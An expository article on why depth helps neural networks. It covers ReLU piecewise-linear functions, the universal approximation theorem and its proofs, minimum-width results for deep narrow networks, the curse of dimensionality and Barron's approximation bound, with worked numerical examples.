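# Why depth helps neural networks: what expressivity results and the universal approximation theorem show, and what they leave open

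## What are depth, width and error in a neural network?

A feedforward neural network is a function that turns a list of input numbers into an output by passing them through successive layers of simple units called neurons. The output depends on adjustable numbers inside the neurons, and training adjusts these numbers so that the function fits a set of examples. Deep learning takes its name from networks with several layers. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) begins its account of the field in 2012, when a deep network called AlexNet clearly outperformed its competitors in the ImageNet image-recognition contest.

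A network with a single layer of neurons between input and output can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, a result called the universal approximation theorem. For some functions, however, such a network needs exponentially more neurons than a deeper network with the same error. Several of the technical terms in these two statements have more than one meaning in the literature.

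### Neurons and layers

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, adds a number called the bias, and applies a fixed function σ, called the activation function. It computes σ(w·x + b), where x is the list of inputs, w is the list of weights, w·x is the weighted sum, and b is the bias. Petersen and Zech credit the idea to McCulloch and Pitts, who proposed it as a model of biological nerve cells. Most of the theory of depth concerns one activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined by ReLU(t) = max(0, t). It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. An older choice is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

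A hidden layer is a group of neurons between input and output that all receive the same inputs. The output layer applies no activation function and only forms a weighted sum plus a constant. A network with one hidden layer of m neurons and a single output therefore computes

N(x) = c + a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ),

where w₁ is the whole list of weights of neuron 1. In a network with two hidden layers, the outputs of these m neurons become the inputs of n further neurons:

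N(x) = c + a₁σ(h₁(x)) + … + aₙσ(hₙ(x)),

hⱼ(x) = dⱼ + vⱼ₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vⱼₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ).

Each hⱼ is a network with one hidden layer. They all share the same m neurons and differ only in the weights v and the constant d. Further hidden layers repeat the step.

Without an activation function between them, any number of layers collapses into one. Two successive layers give W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), which is again a weighted sum plus a constant, or an affine function (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). Biases are also needed, because a ReLU network without them always outputs 0 when its input is 0, and so cannot approximate even the constant function 1 on a region that contains 0 (Peyré, 2026, *From MLP universality to ConvNet Universality*).

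The width of a network is the number of neurons in its widest hidden layer, and its size is the total number of hidden neurons. Some authors measure size by the number of weights and biases instead, which can grow at a different rate. With 10 inputs and one output, a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons has 1,201 weights and biases. Adding a second hidden layer of 100 neurons doubles the number of hidden neurons but raises the number of weights and biases to 11,301, because each new neuron has 100 inputs. The choice of measure hardly matters for exponential gaps, since a network with s hidden neurons and d inputs has at most roughly (s + d)² weights. It can matter a good deal when comparing two real networks "of equal size".

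### How authors count depth

From here on, depth means the number of hidden layers, and a shallow network is one with a single hidden layer. Petersen and Zech use this convention, as do *Nonlinear Approximation and (Deep) ReLU Networks* (2019) and *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026). Much of the literature on depth defines it as the number of hidden layers plus one, including *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (2016) and Safran, Reichman and Valiant's *How Many Neurons Does it Take to Approximate the Maximum?* (2023). *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, by Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), gets the same number by counting affine maps. A "depth 2" network in these works has one hidden layer, as does Peyré's "two-layer" network.

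The maximum of two numbers shows how far the labels can diverge. Three neurons in one hidden layer compute it exactly:

max(x, y) = ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y) + ReLU(x − y).

*Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes a three-neuron network for this task as having depth 2 and size 3. Petersen and Zech define depth as the number of hidden layers and size as the number of nonzero weights, so by their count the network above has depth 1 and size 7. A published "separation between depth 2 and depth 3" is therefore usually between one and two hidden layers, but this depends on the paper's definitions.

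### The hat function and piecewise-linear functions

Two ReLU neurons are enough for an example by hand. On the interval from 0 to 1, let

g(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 1/2).

Both neurons have input weight 1. Their biases are 0 and −1/2, and their output weights are 2 and −4.

| x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1/2) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
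| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The graph rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 and then falls in a straight line back to 0, which is why it is called a "hat function". Up to x = 1/2, only the neuron ReLU(x) is active, and the slope is 2. Beyond that point, the other neuron adds a slope of −4, making the total −2. The formula keeps falling to the right of x = 1, so keeping the function at zero there requires a third neuron, 2 ReLU(x − 1), to cancel the remaining slope. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) also gives a count of two neurons on the interval and three on the whole line.

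The example shows why every ReLU network computes a piecewise-linear function, meaning a continuous function made of finitely many flat pieces. With one input, each neuron in the first hidden layer has one breakpoint, where its weighted sum changes sign, so a layer of m neurons gives at most m breakpoints. Between breakpoints, every neuron is either zero or affine, so any weighted sum of the neurons is affine too. With two inputs, each neuron's breakpoint becomes a line in the plane, and with three inputs it becomes a plane in space. The function is then affine on each polygon or polyhedron between these boundaries.

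Later hidden layers preserve this structure but can add breakpoints faster. For example, the single neuron ReLU(g(x) − 1/2), placed in a second hidden layer on top of the hat, is zero until x = 1/4, rises to 1/2 at x = 1/2, and returns to zero at x = 3/4. This one neuron adds two breakpoints, at 1/4 and 3/4, because the hat crosses the height 1/2 twice. If we repeatedly compose the hat with itself, the number of breakpoints grows exponentially with the number of compositions.

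Conversely, any piecewise-linear function can be computed exactly by some ReLU network. For one input on an interval, the network can use a neuron ReLU(x − t) for the left end and for each breakpoint t, with an output weight equal to the change of slope there. In the hat, the slope changes by 2 at x = 0 and by −4 at x = 1/2, and these are the two output weights. For several inputs, Petersen and Zech write the function as a maximum of minima of affine functions and build it from the three-neuron network for the maximum. That construction uses many hidden layers, and determining how many are necessary is a separate and much harder problem.

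### Three ways to compare a network with its target

The target function, f, is the function a network should match, and N is the function the network computes. The uniform error over a region is the largest gap |N(x) − f(x)| for any x in the region. The average error is the mean of the squared gap, (N(x) − f(x))², over inputs x drawn from a stated probability distribution. Exact representation means that N(x) = f(x) at every input.

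These measures can differ greatly for the same network. Suppose the target is the constant 0 on the interval from 0 to 1, and a network with three neurons computes a triangular spike of height 1 and base width 0.003. Its uniform error is 1. If the inputs are spread evenly over the interval, its average squared error is only 0.001, because almost no inputs fall on the spike. If the inputs are instead spread evenly over the base of the spike, the average squared error is 1/3. Making the base a thousand times narrower requires larger weights but no extra neurons. This lowers the average squared error over the whole interval to one in a million, while the uniform error stays at 1.

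Saying that two networks have "equal error" is therefore meaningful only after choosing an error measure and the region or distribution it applies to. The choice also determines how strong a theorem is. If the uniform error is at most ε, the average error is at most ε² under every distribution on the same region, but the spike shows that a small average error does not bound the uniform error. A construction is therefore a stronger result when it achieves a small uniform error. An impossibility result is stronger when it concerns average error because, as Safran and colleagues note, a proof that small networks cannot reach a low average error also rules out a low uniform error.

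Exact representation is stricter still. Safran and colleagues cite a proof by Mukherjee and Basu that no ReLU network with one hidden layer, however wide, computes the maximum of three numbers exactly. This is consistent with the universal approximation theorem, by which such networks, if wide enough, can approximate the maximum to within any positive uniform error on a bounded region.

Whether an error is large or small also depends on the size of the target's values. A network that outputs 0 everywhere is within 0.01 of any target whose values lie between −0.01 and 0.01. The target's steepness matters too. It is measured by the Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast a function can change as its input moves. The hat g has Lipschitz constant 2, and the narrow spike has one of about 667. Safran, Eldan and Shamir (2019), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, observe that dividing a target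 with Lipschitz constant L by L gives a gentler function with Lipschitz constant 1. If the original was hard to approximate to within ε, the gentler one is hard to approximate only to within ε/L. Some well-known theorems about depth use very steep functions, so this rescaling can change how striking their results look.

### Polynomial and exponential growth

Theorems about depth usually describe how the number of neurons needed grows as some quantity increases, often the number of inputs d or the required precision 1/ε. Growth is polynomial if it is bounded by a fixed power, such as d², and exponential if it behaves like 2ᵈ. For d = 100, d² is 10,000 neurons, which fit easily on a laptop, while 2ᵈ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, more than any computer could store. A depth separation is a theorem showing that a small deeper network computes or approximates some function that a shallower network can match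 only if it is far larger.

A lower bound that grows exponentially can still be small for a particular d. For example, 2^(d/100) grows exponentially but equals only 2 at d = 100. One of the lower bounds that Safran, Eldan and Shamir prove has the form c₃ exp(c₄d), with positive constants whose values they do not state. It describes growth as d increases without limit, but does not give a neuron count for a network with 100 inputs.

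### Where the error of a trained network comes from

Everything so far concerns expressivity: which functions a network of given depth and size can represent or approximate for some choice of weights, however one finds them. A trained network has further sources of error. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, start from a family of candidate functions, which here could be all ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 50 neurons. They compare functions by their risk, the average loss on fresh data, and split the excess of the trained network's risk over the lowest possible risk into three parts:

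- Approximation error is the risk of the best network in the family minus the risk of the best predictor of any kind.
- Estimation error is the risk of the network that fits the training examples best, minus the risk of the best network in the family.
- Optimisation error is the risk of the network that training actually returns, minus the risk of the one that fits the training examples best.

When these errors are added together, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the total excess. Jiao and colleagues call the part due to limited data "statistical error" and measure optimisation error on the training examples, so their decomposition gives an upper bound on the total instead of an equation.

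The hat function illustrates all three kinds of error. A network with one hidden neuron is constant on one side of its breakpoint, whereas the hat slopes on both sides, so the one-neuron family has a positive approximation error. With two neurons that error is zero. Now suppose that the only training examples lie at x = 0, 1/4 and 1/2. The function 2 ReLU(x) fits them perfectly but gives 2 instead of 0 at x = 1, which is estimation error. Finally, suppose that examples are plentiful but one of the two neurons starts as ReLU(x − 2). It outputs 0 on the whole interval, and small changes to its weights don't change that output. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the weights in small steps in whichever direction reduces the training error, so it leaves this neuron unchanged. Petersen and Zech call this the problem of "dead neurons". The one working neuron cannot form a hat,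 so the network has optimisation error even though some two-neuron network matches the hat exactly.

Expressivity theorems bound only the approximation error. When the loss is the squared gap, this is the smallest average error the family can achieve under the data distribution, which is one reason many depth separations use the average measure. Lower bounds on it also apply to training. If no network of a given depth and width has an average error below 0.1, no training method can produce one that does. Upper bounds establish only that good weights exist, so they don't guarantee that training will find them. Enlarging the family to include such weights can even hurt learning because, as Bottou and Bousquet note, larger families have smaller approximation errors but higher estimation errors.

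## What does the universal approximation theorem say, and why is it true?

The universal approximation theorem is about networks with one hidden layer and about uniform error. Fix a continuous activation function σ that is not a polynomial, such as ReLU or the sigmoid. For every compact set K of inputs, every continuous target f on K and every tolerance ε > 0, there exist a width m and a choice of weights and biases for which the network N satisfies

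|N(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in K.

A compact set is one that is bounded and contains its boundary, such as the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints. The width m is chosen after the target and the tolerance ε, so a harder target or a smaller ε may need a larger m. The theorem does not guarantee that a single fixed width, such as 1,000 neurons, is enough for all targets.

Both restrictions on the target are necessary. If f jumps from 0 to 1 at some point, a continuous network has an error of at least 1/2 somewhere near the jump. On the whole real line, a ReLU network with one input has only finitely many breakpoints, so its graph is eventually a straight line in each direction, and its error on a target such as x² grows without bound.

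The result for one hidden layer and one output extends to networks with more of either. A network with several outputs can be built by placing separate networks side by side, one for each output. Kidger and Lyons (2019) note in *Universal Approximation with Deep Narrow Networks* that any extra hidden layers only have to pass their inputs on approximately unchanged.

### Who proved it

Augustine (2024), in *A Survey on Universal Approximation Theorems*, lists proofs from the 1980s that needed two hidden layers, and a proof by Irie and Miyake that needed infinitely many neurons. Three papers then proved the theorem for one hidden layer with finitely many neurons in 1989, by Cybenko, by Funahashi, and by Hornik, Stinchcombe and White. All three covered sigmoidal activations, which tend to 0 as the input goes to negative infinity and to 1 as it goes to positive infinity. Mukherjee and Talukdar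 (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, remark that the three proofs use quite different techniques.

In 1991 Hornik extended the result to any continuous activation that is bounded and not constant, which still left out ReLU. In 1993 Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken showed that a continuous activation works if and only if it is not a polynomial. Mukherjee and Talukdar report that Pinkus later traced this result to work by Schwartz from 1944.

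### Why the activation must not be a polynomial

If σ(t) = t², each neuron computes (w·x + b)², a polynomial of degree 2, and a weighted sum of any number of such neurons still has degree at most 2.

Such a network can fail badly on a cubic target. On the interval from −1 to 1, the function f(x) = 4x³ − 3x takes the values −1, 1, −1 and 1 at x = −1, −1/2, 1/2 and 1. A network with uniform error below 1 would have to match the sign of f at all four points, so it would cross zero at least three times. But the network's output is a polynomial of degree at most 2, which crosses zero at most twice. Every network with this activation and one hidden layer therefore has a uniform error of at least 1, which is the error of a network that always outputs 0.

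Hutter, in *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory*, gives a short argument for the converse when σ is smooth and the network has one input. Two neurons with nearly equal weights can imitate a derivative. For a small number h,

[σ(θ + ht) − 2σ(θ) + σ(θ − ht)] / h² ≈ σ″(θ) t².

The left side is a network with two neurons and a constant, and the right side is a multiple of t². For example, with σ(t) = eᵗ, θ = 0 and h = 0.1, the left side equals 1.0008 at t = 1. Higher derivatives produce t³, t⁴ and so on, each with one more neuron. If σ is not a polynomial, there is some θ at which none of its derivatives is zero, so networks can approximate every power of t and therefore every polynomial. A polynomial activation of degree p has no nonzero derivatives beyond the p-th, so this method produces no power higher than tᵖ. By Weierstrass's theorem of 1885, polynomials can approximate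 every continuous function on a closed interval, so networks with a non-polynomial σ can too.

This construction requires large output weights, which are 100 in the example and grow without limit as h shrinks. For activations with corners, such as ReLU, we first average many slightly shifted copies of σ to get a smooth function, then apply the same argument. ReLU also has a more direct proof.

### One input: joining the dots

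Suppose f is a function on the interval from 0 to 1 with Lipschitz constant L. If we divide the interval into n equal pieces of length h = 1/n and join the values of f at neighbouring division points with straight lines, we get a piecewise linear function. A ReLU network N with one neuron per piece computes this function exactly, with output weights equal to the changes of slope, as for the hat function.

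To bound its error, take a point x that lies a fraction θ of the way along a piece from a to a + h. There N(x) = (1 − θ)f(a) + θf(a + h). The value f(x) differs from f(a) by at most Lθh and from f(a + h) by at most L(1 − θ)h, so

|N(x) − f(x)| ≤ (1 − θ)·Lθh + θ·L(1 − θ)h = 2θ(1 − θ)Lh ≤ Lh/2.

The error is therefore at most ε once n is at least L/(2ε). For L = 1 and ε = 0.01, that is 50 pieces and 50 neurons. Mukherjee and Talukdar give the same proof for neurons that jump from 0 to 1. Their network is flat on each piece, and the bound doubles to L/ε, or 100 neurons in this example.

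Many targets need far fewer pieces. If the second derivative of f never exceeds B in size, the error of the straight lines is at most Bh²/8, the bound that Peyré uses for the exponential function. For sin x on the same interval, four pieces already bring the error below 0.01. The square root is infinitely steep at 0, so it has no Lipschitz constant. Its error on the first piece is √h/4, so it takes 625 equal pieces to bring the error down to 0.01. The method still works, because any continuous function on a closed interval varies by less than ε on every piece once the pieces are short enough.

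### From one input to many

A neuron with several inputs depends on them only through the single number w·x, so it varies in one direction and is constant in all others. It is not obvious that sums of such functions can produce every continuous function. The product of two inputs shows how they manage it. Kidger and Lyons use the identity

xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4,

in which each square depends on one direction only. If x and y lie between 0 and 1, then x + y and x − y each range over an interval of length 2. Replacing each square by five straight pieces takes ten ReLU neurons in total, and the result is within 0.01 of xy on the whole unit square.

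The general proof relies on the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which applies to a family of continuous functions on a compact set. Suppose the family contains the constants and is closed under addition and multiplication. If, for any two different points, some function in the family takes different values at them, then the family approximates every continuous function on the set.

ReLU networks with one hidden layer do not satisfy the product condition, because ReLU(x)·ReLU(x) equals x² for positive x, which is not piecewise linear. Sums of exponentials do satisfy it, because e^(q·x) · e^(r·x) = e^((q + r)·x). For any two distinct points x and y, the exponential with q = x − y also takes different values at x and y, because q·x and q·y differ by the squared distance between the points. Sums of cosines also satisfy the product condition, because the product of two cosines is half the sum of two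 other cosines.

Peyré turns this into a proof for ordinary activations in two steps:

1. Choose a finite sum P(x) = c₁e^(q₁·x) + … + c_J e^(q_J·x) that is within ε/2 of the target on K.
2. On K, every qⱼ·x stays within some interval from −R to R. Approximate the one-input function eᵗ on that interval by a ReLU network, by joining the dots, and substitute qⱼ·x for t.

If the second step is accurate enough, all the replacements together add less than ε/2 to the error. The substitution needs no second hidden layer, since ReLU(α(q·x) + β) is a single neuron with weights αq and bias β. The Stone–Weierstrass theorem gives no information about how many exponentials the first step needs.

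Cybenko instead argued by contradiction. If the networks could not approximate some continuous function on K arbitrarily closely, the Hahn–Banach and Riesz theorems from functional analysis would guarantee a distribution of positive and negative mass over K that is not zero everywhere but gives every neuron a weighted total of zero. The weighted total is the neuron's output multiplied by the mass at each point and added up over K. A sigmoid approaches a step as it gets steeper, so the mass on each side of every flat boundary must also total zero. Weighted sums of thin slices between parallel boundaries approximate sine and cosine waves, so every such wave has a weighted total of zero too. Only a mass distribution that is zero everywhere has this property, which contradicts the assumption. The proof is short, but it doesn't show how to build an approximating network.

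### Narrow networks of unlimited depth

Another version of the theorem fixes the width and lets the depth grow. *The Expressive Power of Neural Networks* (Lu et al., 2017) proved an early form of it. The paper measures the error between a network N and a function f as the integral of |N(x) − f(x)| over the whole input space. It shows that ReLU networks of width d + 4 can make this error as small as desired for any function f of d inputs, provided the integral of |f(x)| is finite. The network it constructs handles one small cube of the input space at a time. In each layer, d neurons carry the inputs forward, two store the sum of the pieces built so far, and two build the piece for the current cube.

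For uniform error on a bounded region, Hanin and Sellke (2017), in *Approximating Continuous Functions by ReLU Nets of Minimal Width*, brought the width down to d + 1 and proved that no smaller width is enough. Again d neurons carry the inputs, which one can shift to be positive so that ReLU leaves them alone. The remaining neuron updates a running value y by comparing it with an affine function ℓ(x):

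max(y, ℓ(x)) = ℓ(x) + ReLU(y − ℓ(x)),

min(y, ℓ(x)) = ℓ(x) − ReLU(ℓ(x) − y).

Each maximum or minimum takes one layer, as in the hat function min(2x, 2 − 2x). To build an arbitrary target f, suppose that the running value g already approximates f on part of the region, and that A is a new point just outside that part. The next step replaces g with max(f(A) − ℓ, min(f(A) + ℓ, g)), where ℓ is zero at A and rises steeply towards the old part. This forces the value close to f(A) near A. Farther away, the two limits are too wide apart to affect g much. Repeating the step covers the region corner by corner, which can take a very large number of layers.

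Kidger and Lyons extended the result to nearly all activations. With d inputs and k outputs, width d + k + 1 is enough for any continuous non-polynomial activation that has a continuous, nonzero derivative at some point. Near such a point the activation is almost a straight line, so a neuron can pass a number on nearly unchanged, which lets the network store it for later layers. Non-affine polynomial activations also work, with width at most d + k + 2. Each further layer of squaring doubles the degree, so the degree limit that rules out polynomials in a single hidden layer disappears when depth is unlimited.

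These constructions store the inputs and the outputs at the same time. *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation* (Park, Yun and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by packing all the inputs into one number. For example, the binary inputs 0.101 and 0.011 become 0.101011. The network then maps this number to another that encodes the outputs, and unpacks the result. *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain* (Kim, Min and Park, 2023) refines the idea for bounded regions. *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation* (Yang, Zhou and Zhou, 2025) covers variants of ReLU such as ELU and SELU, which replace its flat part with a curve. In the table, "total error" means the squared gap, or another fixed power of the gap, added up over the region.

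| Inputs, outputs | Error and region | Activation | Minimum width | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d, 1 | uniform, bounded | ReLU | d + 1 | Hanin and Sellke |
| d, k | uniform, bounded | ReLU | from d + 1 to d + k | Hanin and Sellke |
| 1, 2 | uniform, bounded | ReLU | 3 | Park and colleagues |
| d, 2d | uniform, bounded | ELU, SELU | 2d + 1 | Yang and colleagues |
| d, k | total, whole space | ReLU | the larger of d + 1 and k | Park and colleagues |
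| d, k | total, unit cube | ReLU | the largest of d, k and 2 | Kim and colleagues |

With one input and two outputs, width 2 is enough for total error but not for uniform error. The target function draws a curve in the plane. This curve may cross itself, and moving every point slightly does not remove the crossing. A width-2 network with a one-to-one activation and invertible weights never sends two inputs to the same point, so its curve cannot cross itself. A width-2 ReLU network is a limit of such networks, so it cannot uniformly approximate a curve with such a crossing. Under total error, the network's curve can go around the end of the curve instead of crossing it, because the detour can use a stretch of inputs so short that it adds little to the error.

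Kim and colleagues proved that the same gap appears in higher dimensions, where approximation in uniform error requires width at least k + 1 whenever k is more than d and at most 2d. This contradicts a 2023 formula, reproduced by Mukherjee and Talukdar, for leaky ReLU, which has a small slope in place of ReLU's flat part. For two inputs (d = 2) and four outputs (k = 4), the formula gives a width of 4, while Kim and colleagues' bound gives 5. The larger number is the credible one, because two surfaces in four-dimensional space can meet at a point in such a way that moving them slightly doesn't separate them.

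### Why a narrow network fails at every depth

If the first hidden layer has fewer neurons than there are inputs, it loses information that later layers cannot recover. With d inputs and d − 1 neurons, the inputs can move in some direction without changing any of the weighted sums. The network's output is constant along that direction, whatever the activation function or later layers. It therefore cannot approximate the squared length of x, which changes in every direction.

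A network of width d can preserve every input direction, so it is less obvious why it fails. With one input and one neuron per layer, each layer either preserves or reverses order, so the network's output cannot both rise and fall. It therefore misses the hat function, which does both, by at least 1/2 at some point.

For networks with two or more inputs, Johnson (2018), in *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators*, first observes that small changes make all the weight matrices invertible and the activation one-to-one. The hidden layers then map the d-dimensional input space continuously into d-dimensional space, without sending two points to the same place. By a classical theorem of topology, such a map sends the inside of a disc or ball to an open set, which contains a small ball around each of its points. The output layer is a weighted sum of the coordinates in this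 space. Unless that sum is constant, a small step from any point in the open set can lower it, so the network's output has no minimum inside the disc or ball.

Hanin and Sellke use the example target (x₁ − 1/2)² + (x₂ − 1/2)², which has its lowest value, 0, at the centre of the unit square and equals 1/4 on the circle of radius 1/2 around it. A network with uniform error below 1/8 on the disc would be below 1/8 at the centre and above 1/8 on the circle, so it would have a lowest point inside the circle. A ReLU network of width 2 cannot have such a point, so its maximum error on the disc is at least 1/8, however many layers it has. The constant function 1/8 also has a maximum error of 1/8, so no width-2 network approximates this target better than a constant does.

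Johnson states the general result in terms of level sets, the sets of inputs on which the output has a given value. If a network is no wider than its input, every connected piece of every level set is unbounded, so no contour line can enclose a hill or a basin. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) gives a topological proof that width d + 1 is necessary for every continuous activation that never switches between increasing and decreasing, including ReLU and the sigmoid.

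The limit applies only to networks in which each layer receives just the outputs of the layer before it. Hanin and Sellke point out that width 1 is enough if connections may skip layers. A shallow network can be turned into one of width 1 by giving each of its neurons its own layer and connecting every such layer directly to the input and the output. *ResNet with one-neuron hidden layers is a Universal Approximator* (2018) shows that residual networks, in which each block adds its result to its own input, are universal even with a single neuron in each hidden layer.

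### Other universal families

Some much older tools are also universal approximators. Polynomials are universal by Weierstrass's theorem in one variable and by the Stone–Weierstrass theorem in several. Finite sums of sines and cosines can uniformly approximate every continuous periodic function. The polynomial degree or number of sines and cosines needed, like the width of a network, depends on the target function and the error tolerance.

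In the proofs above, a network with one input reproduces a table of values joined by straight lines. The table alone has the same guarantee, since 51 stored values are enough to approximate any target with Lipschitz constant 1 to within 0.01. With many inputs, the network approximates a sum of exponentials that was already close to the target. Universality is therefore not a reason to prefer a neural network to a polynomial, a Fourier sum or a table.

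## What does the universal approximation theorem leave out?

The universal approximation theorem gives no bound on the number of neurons a network needs, and a case for neural networks over polynomials or tables would have to rest on that number. No single bound could cover every continuous target. On the interval from 0 to 1, the wave cos(2πkx) alternates between 1 and −1 at 2k + 1 evenly spaced points. A network with uniform error below 1 has the same sign as the wave at these points, so it crosses zero at least 2k times. A shallow ReLU network with m neurons has at most m + 1 straight pieces, and each piece crosses zero at most once, so m must be at least 2k − 1. A shallow ReLU network with 1,000 neurons therefore cannot approximate the wave with k = 501 with less uniform error than the constant 0, whatever its weights.

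Bounds become possible once we restrict the targets, and the usual restriction is on their smoothness.

### The curse of dimensionality

Suppose a target with d inputs has Lipschitz constant 1 on the unit cube. Cutting each side of the cube into 1/δ equal parts produces (1/δ)ᵈ cells. Within one cell the target varies by an amount proportional to δ, so a table with one value per cell has a uniform error of order δ. With δ = 0.1, the table has 10 entries for one input, 100 for two and 10¹⁰ for ten. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, which have 784 inputs, it has 10⁷⁸⁴ entries. This exponential growth with the number of inputs is called the "curse of dimensionality". A target that is merely continuous can need an even larger table, because some δ always achieves the desired error but there is no general limit on how small it has to be.

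Smoother targets need fewer cells. If the target has s bounded derivatives, we can store a polynomial of degree s − 1 in each cell instead of a single value, and the error falls to order δˢ. An error of ε then requires δ = ε^(1/s), so the number of cells is

(1/δ)ᵈ = ε^(−d/s).

For ten inputs and ε = 0.1, this gives 10¹⁰ cells with one derivative, 10⁵ with two and only 10 with ten. The last figure is misleadingly low because the formula leaves out constants such as the number of polynomial coefficients, which is 92,378 for degree 9 in ten variables.

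The count for shallow networks grows the same way. A single neuron varies in only one direction, so it cannot mark out a cell, but shallow networks can approximate polynomials. Polynomials of degree m on the whole cube have on the order of mᵈ coefficients and reach an error of order m^(−s), so an error of ε again takes on the order of ε^(−d/s) coefficients. Mukherjee and Talukdar credit Mhaskar (1996) with proving that shallow networks achieve the best possible rate for targets with a given number of derivatives. For s = 1, Chong (2020), in *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks*, derives a count of order ε^(−d) directly.

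Mhaskar's rate needs a smooth activation such as the sigmoid. With ReLU and one hidden layer, extra derivatives of the target function soon stop improving the rate. On the unit interval, the output of such a network with m neurons consists of at most m + 1 straight pieces, so at least one piece has length 1/(m + 1) or more. On a piece of length h, any straight line differs from x² by at least h²/8 somewhere. Approximating x² to within one in a million therefore takes at least 353 neurons, even though x² has derivatives of every order.

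The exponential growth comes from the family of targets, not from an inefficient construction. We can build a target by putting a small pyramid, pointing up or down, in each cell of side δ, with its height at each point equal to the distance to the cell's boundary. Every pattern of ups and downs has Lipschitz constant 1, and any two patterns differ by δ at the centre of some cell. No network can approximate both with error below δ/2, so achieving that error for every pattern requires 2^((1/δ)ᵈ) different networks. If a network's weights occupy B bits in total, they have at most 2^B settings, so B must be at least (1/δ)ᵈ. For ten inputs and an error of 0.01, cells of side 1/49 give a lower bound of 49¹⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁶ bits. This argument holds for any number of layers, so extra depth cannot remove the exponential growth for this family, though it can for some narrower ones.

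### A family of targets with a milder bound

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, found a different way to restrict the targets, based on frequencies. Many functions are combinations of waves of the form cos(ω·x + phase). The direction of ω is the direction in which the wave varies, its length |ω| is the frequency, and the size of the Fourier transform f̂(ω) measures the wave's amplitude. Barron adds up the amplitudes, weighting each by its frequency:

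C = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω.

A target with strong high-frequency waves has a large C. If C is finite, then for every n and every sigmoidal activation there is a shallow network N with n neurons such that

average of (N(x) − f(x))² ≤ (2rC)²/n,

where the average is over any chosen probability distribution on the ball of radius r around 0. The number of inputs does not appear. For r = 1 and C = 5, an average error of 0.01 takes at most 10,000 neurons, whether the network has two inputs or a thousand. The bound carries over to ReLU with 2n neurons, because ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) is itself a sigmoidal function.

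The proof uses random sampling, like an opinion poll, whose accuracy depends on the number of respondents and hardly at all on the size of the population. Here the population is an infinite collection of step functions. The target minus the constant f(0) is a weighted average of waves, with weights proportional to |ω||f̂(ω)|. Each wave depends only on the number ω·x, so a sum of step functions can approximate it closely. An average of step functions whose values never exceed 2rC in size can therefore approximate the target minus f(0) as closely as we like.

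If we draw n of these steps at random and average them, the expected result at each x is f(x) − f(0). The variance of a single draw is at most (2rC)², so the expected squared error of the average is at most (2rC)²/n, both at each x and averaged over x. At least one set of n steps must do no worse than the expected error, and replacing its steps with very steep sigmoids turns it into a network. Mukherjee and Talukdar report that Makovoz (1996) later improved the bound by a factor of n^(−1/d), with a matching lower bound. For d = 100 inputs and n = 10,000 neurons, this factor lowers the bound by only 9%.

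The steps have to be chosen to suit the target. Barron also considered methods that choose n functions in advance and adjust only the coefficients, as polynomial and Fourier approximation do. For any such choice, the worst average error over targets with the same C is at least of order n^(−2/d). With ten inputs, reducing n^(−2/d) to 0.01 takes 10¹⁰ functions. The ability to fit the steps to the target gives neural networks an advantage over these older methods that does not follow from universality.

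The bound can still depend on the number of inputs, d, through C, which Barron warns is often exponentially large in d. One example is the sum of the waves cos(ω·x) over all 2ᵈ vectors ω whose entries are each 1 or 2, where every wave has amplitude 2^(−d/2). On the cube with sides from 0 to 2π, the sum has a mean square of 1/2 for every d, so its typical size does not grow with d. But the amplitudes add up to 2^(d/2) and every frequency is at least √d, so C² is at least d·2ᵈ. With 30 inputs that is about 3 × 10¹⁰, which is too large for the bound to be useful for a network of ordinary size.

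For other targets, C stays modest. The bell-shaped function exp(−|x|²/2) has C at most √d. With 100 inputs and r = 1, this gives 40,000 neurons for an average error of 0.01. Barron argues that functions in science and engineering are often built from simple parts by operations that keep C moderate. The theorem does not prove this about real targets, but it is a reasonable hope.

A finite C is also a strong requirement in high dimensions. Barron's sufficient condition on derivatives requires more than 1 + d/2 of them, which means seven for ten inputs. With s = d/2 derivatives, the older count ε^(−d/s) already falls to ε^(−2), the same power of ε as in the new bound. The new bound therefore avoids the curse of dimensionality partly by restricting the target functions more as d grows. Even for these functions, the traditional methods remain impractical because they start with exponentially many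 terms.

### Finding the weights

Linear interpolation between known values of the target function gives explicit weights for the network. But it requires the target's value at every grid point, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

One could instead pick the hidden neurons at random and fit only the output weights, which is an ordinary least-squares problem. Chong proves that these networks are still universal with probability 1, provided the random weights come from a suitable range. But neurons chosen without regard to the target are functions fixed in advance, so the n^(−2/d) limit applies to them, and the width needed again grows exponentially with the dimension d.

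Barron shows that a network can keep the 1/n rate if we add neurons one at a time, choosing each one well and leaving the earlier ones alone. Each step is then a smaller search, but it still has many local optima. In 1993 he knew of no algorithm that provably produces accurate networks for this family in time polynomial in d. *Constructive Universal Approximation and Sure Convergence for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) still describes theories that combine approximation guarantees with an explicit training procedure as preliminary, and typically limited to shallow networks and simple targets. How well gradient descent works in practice is a separate question.

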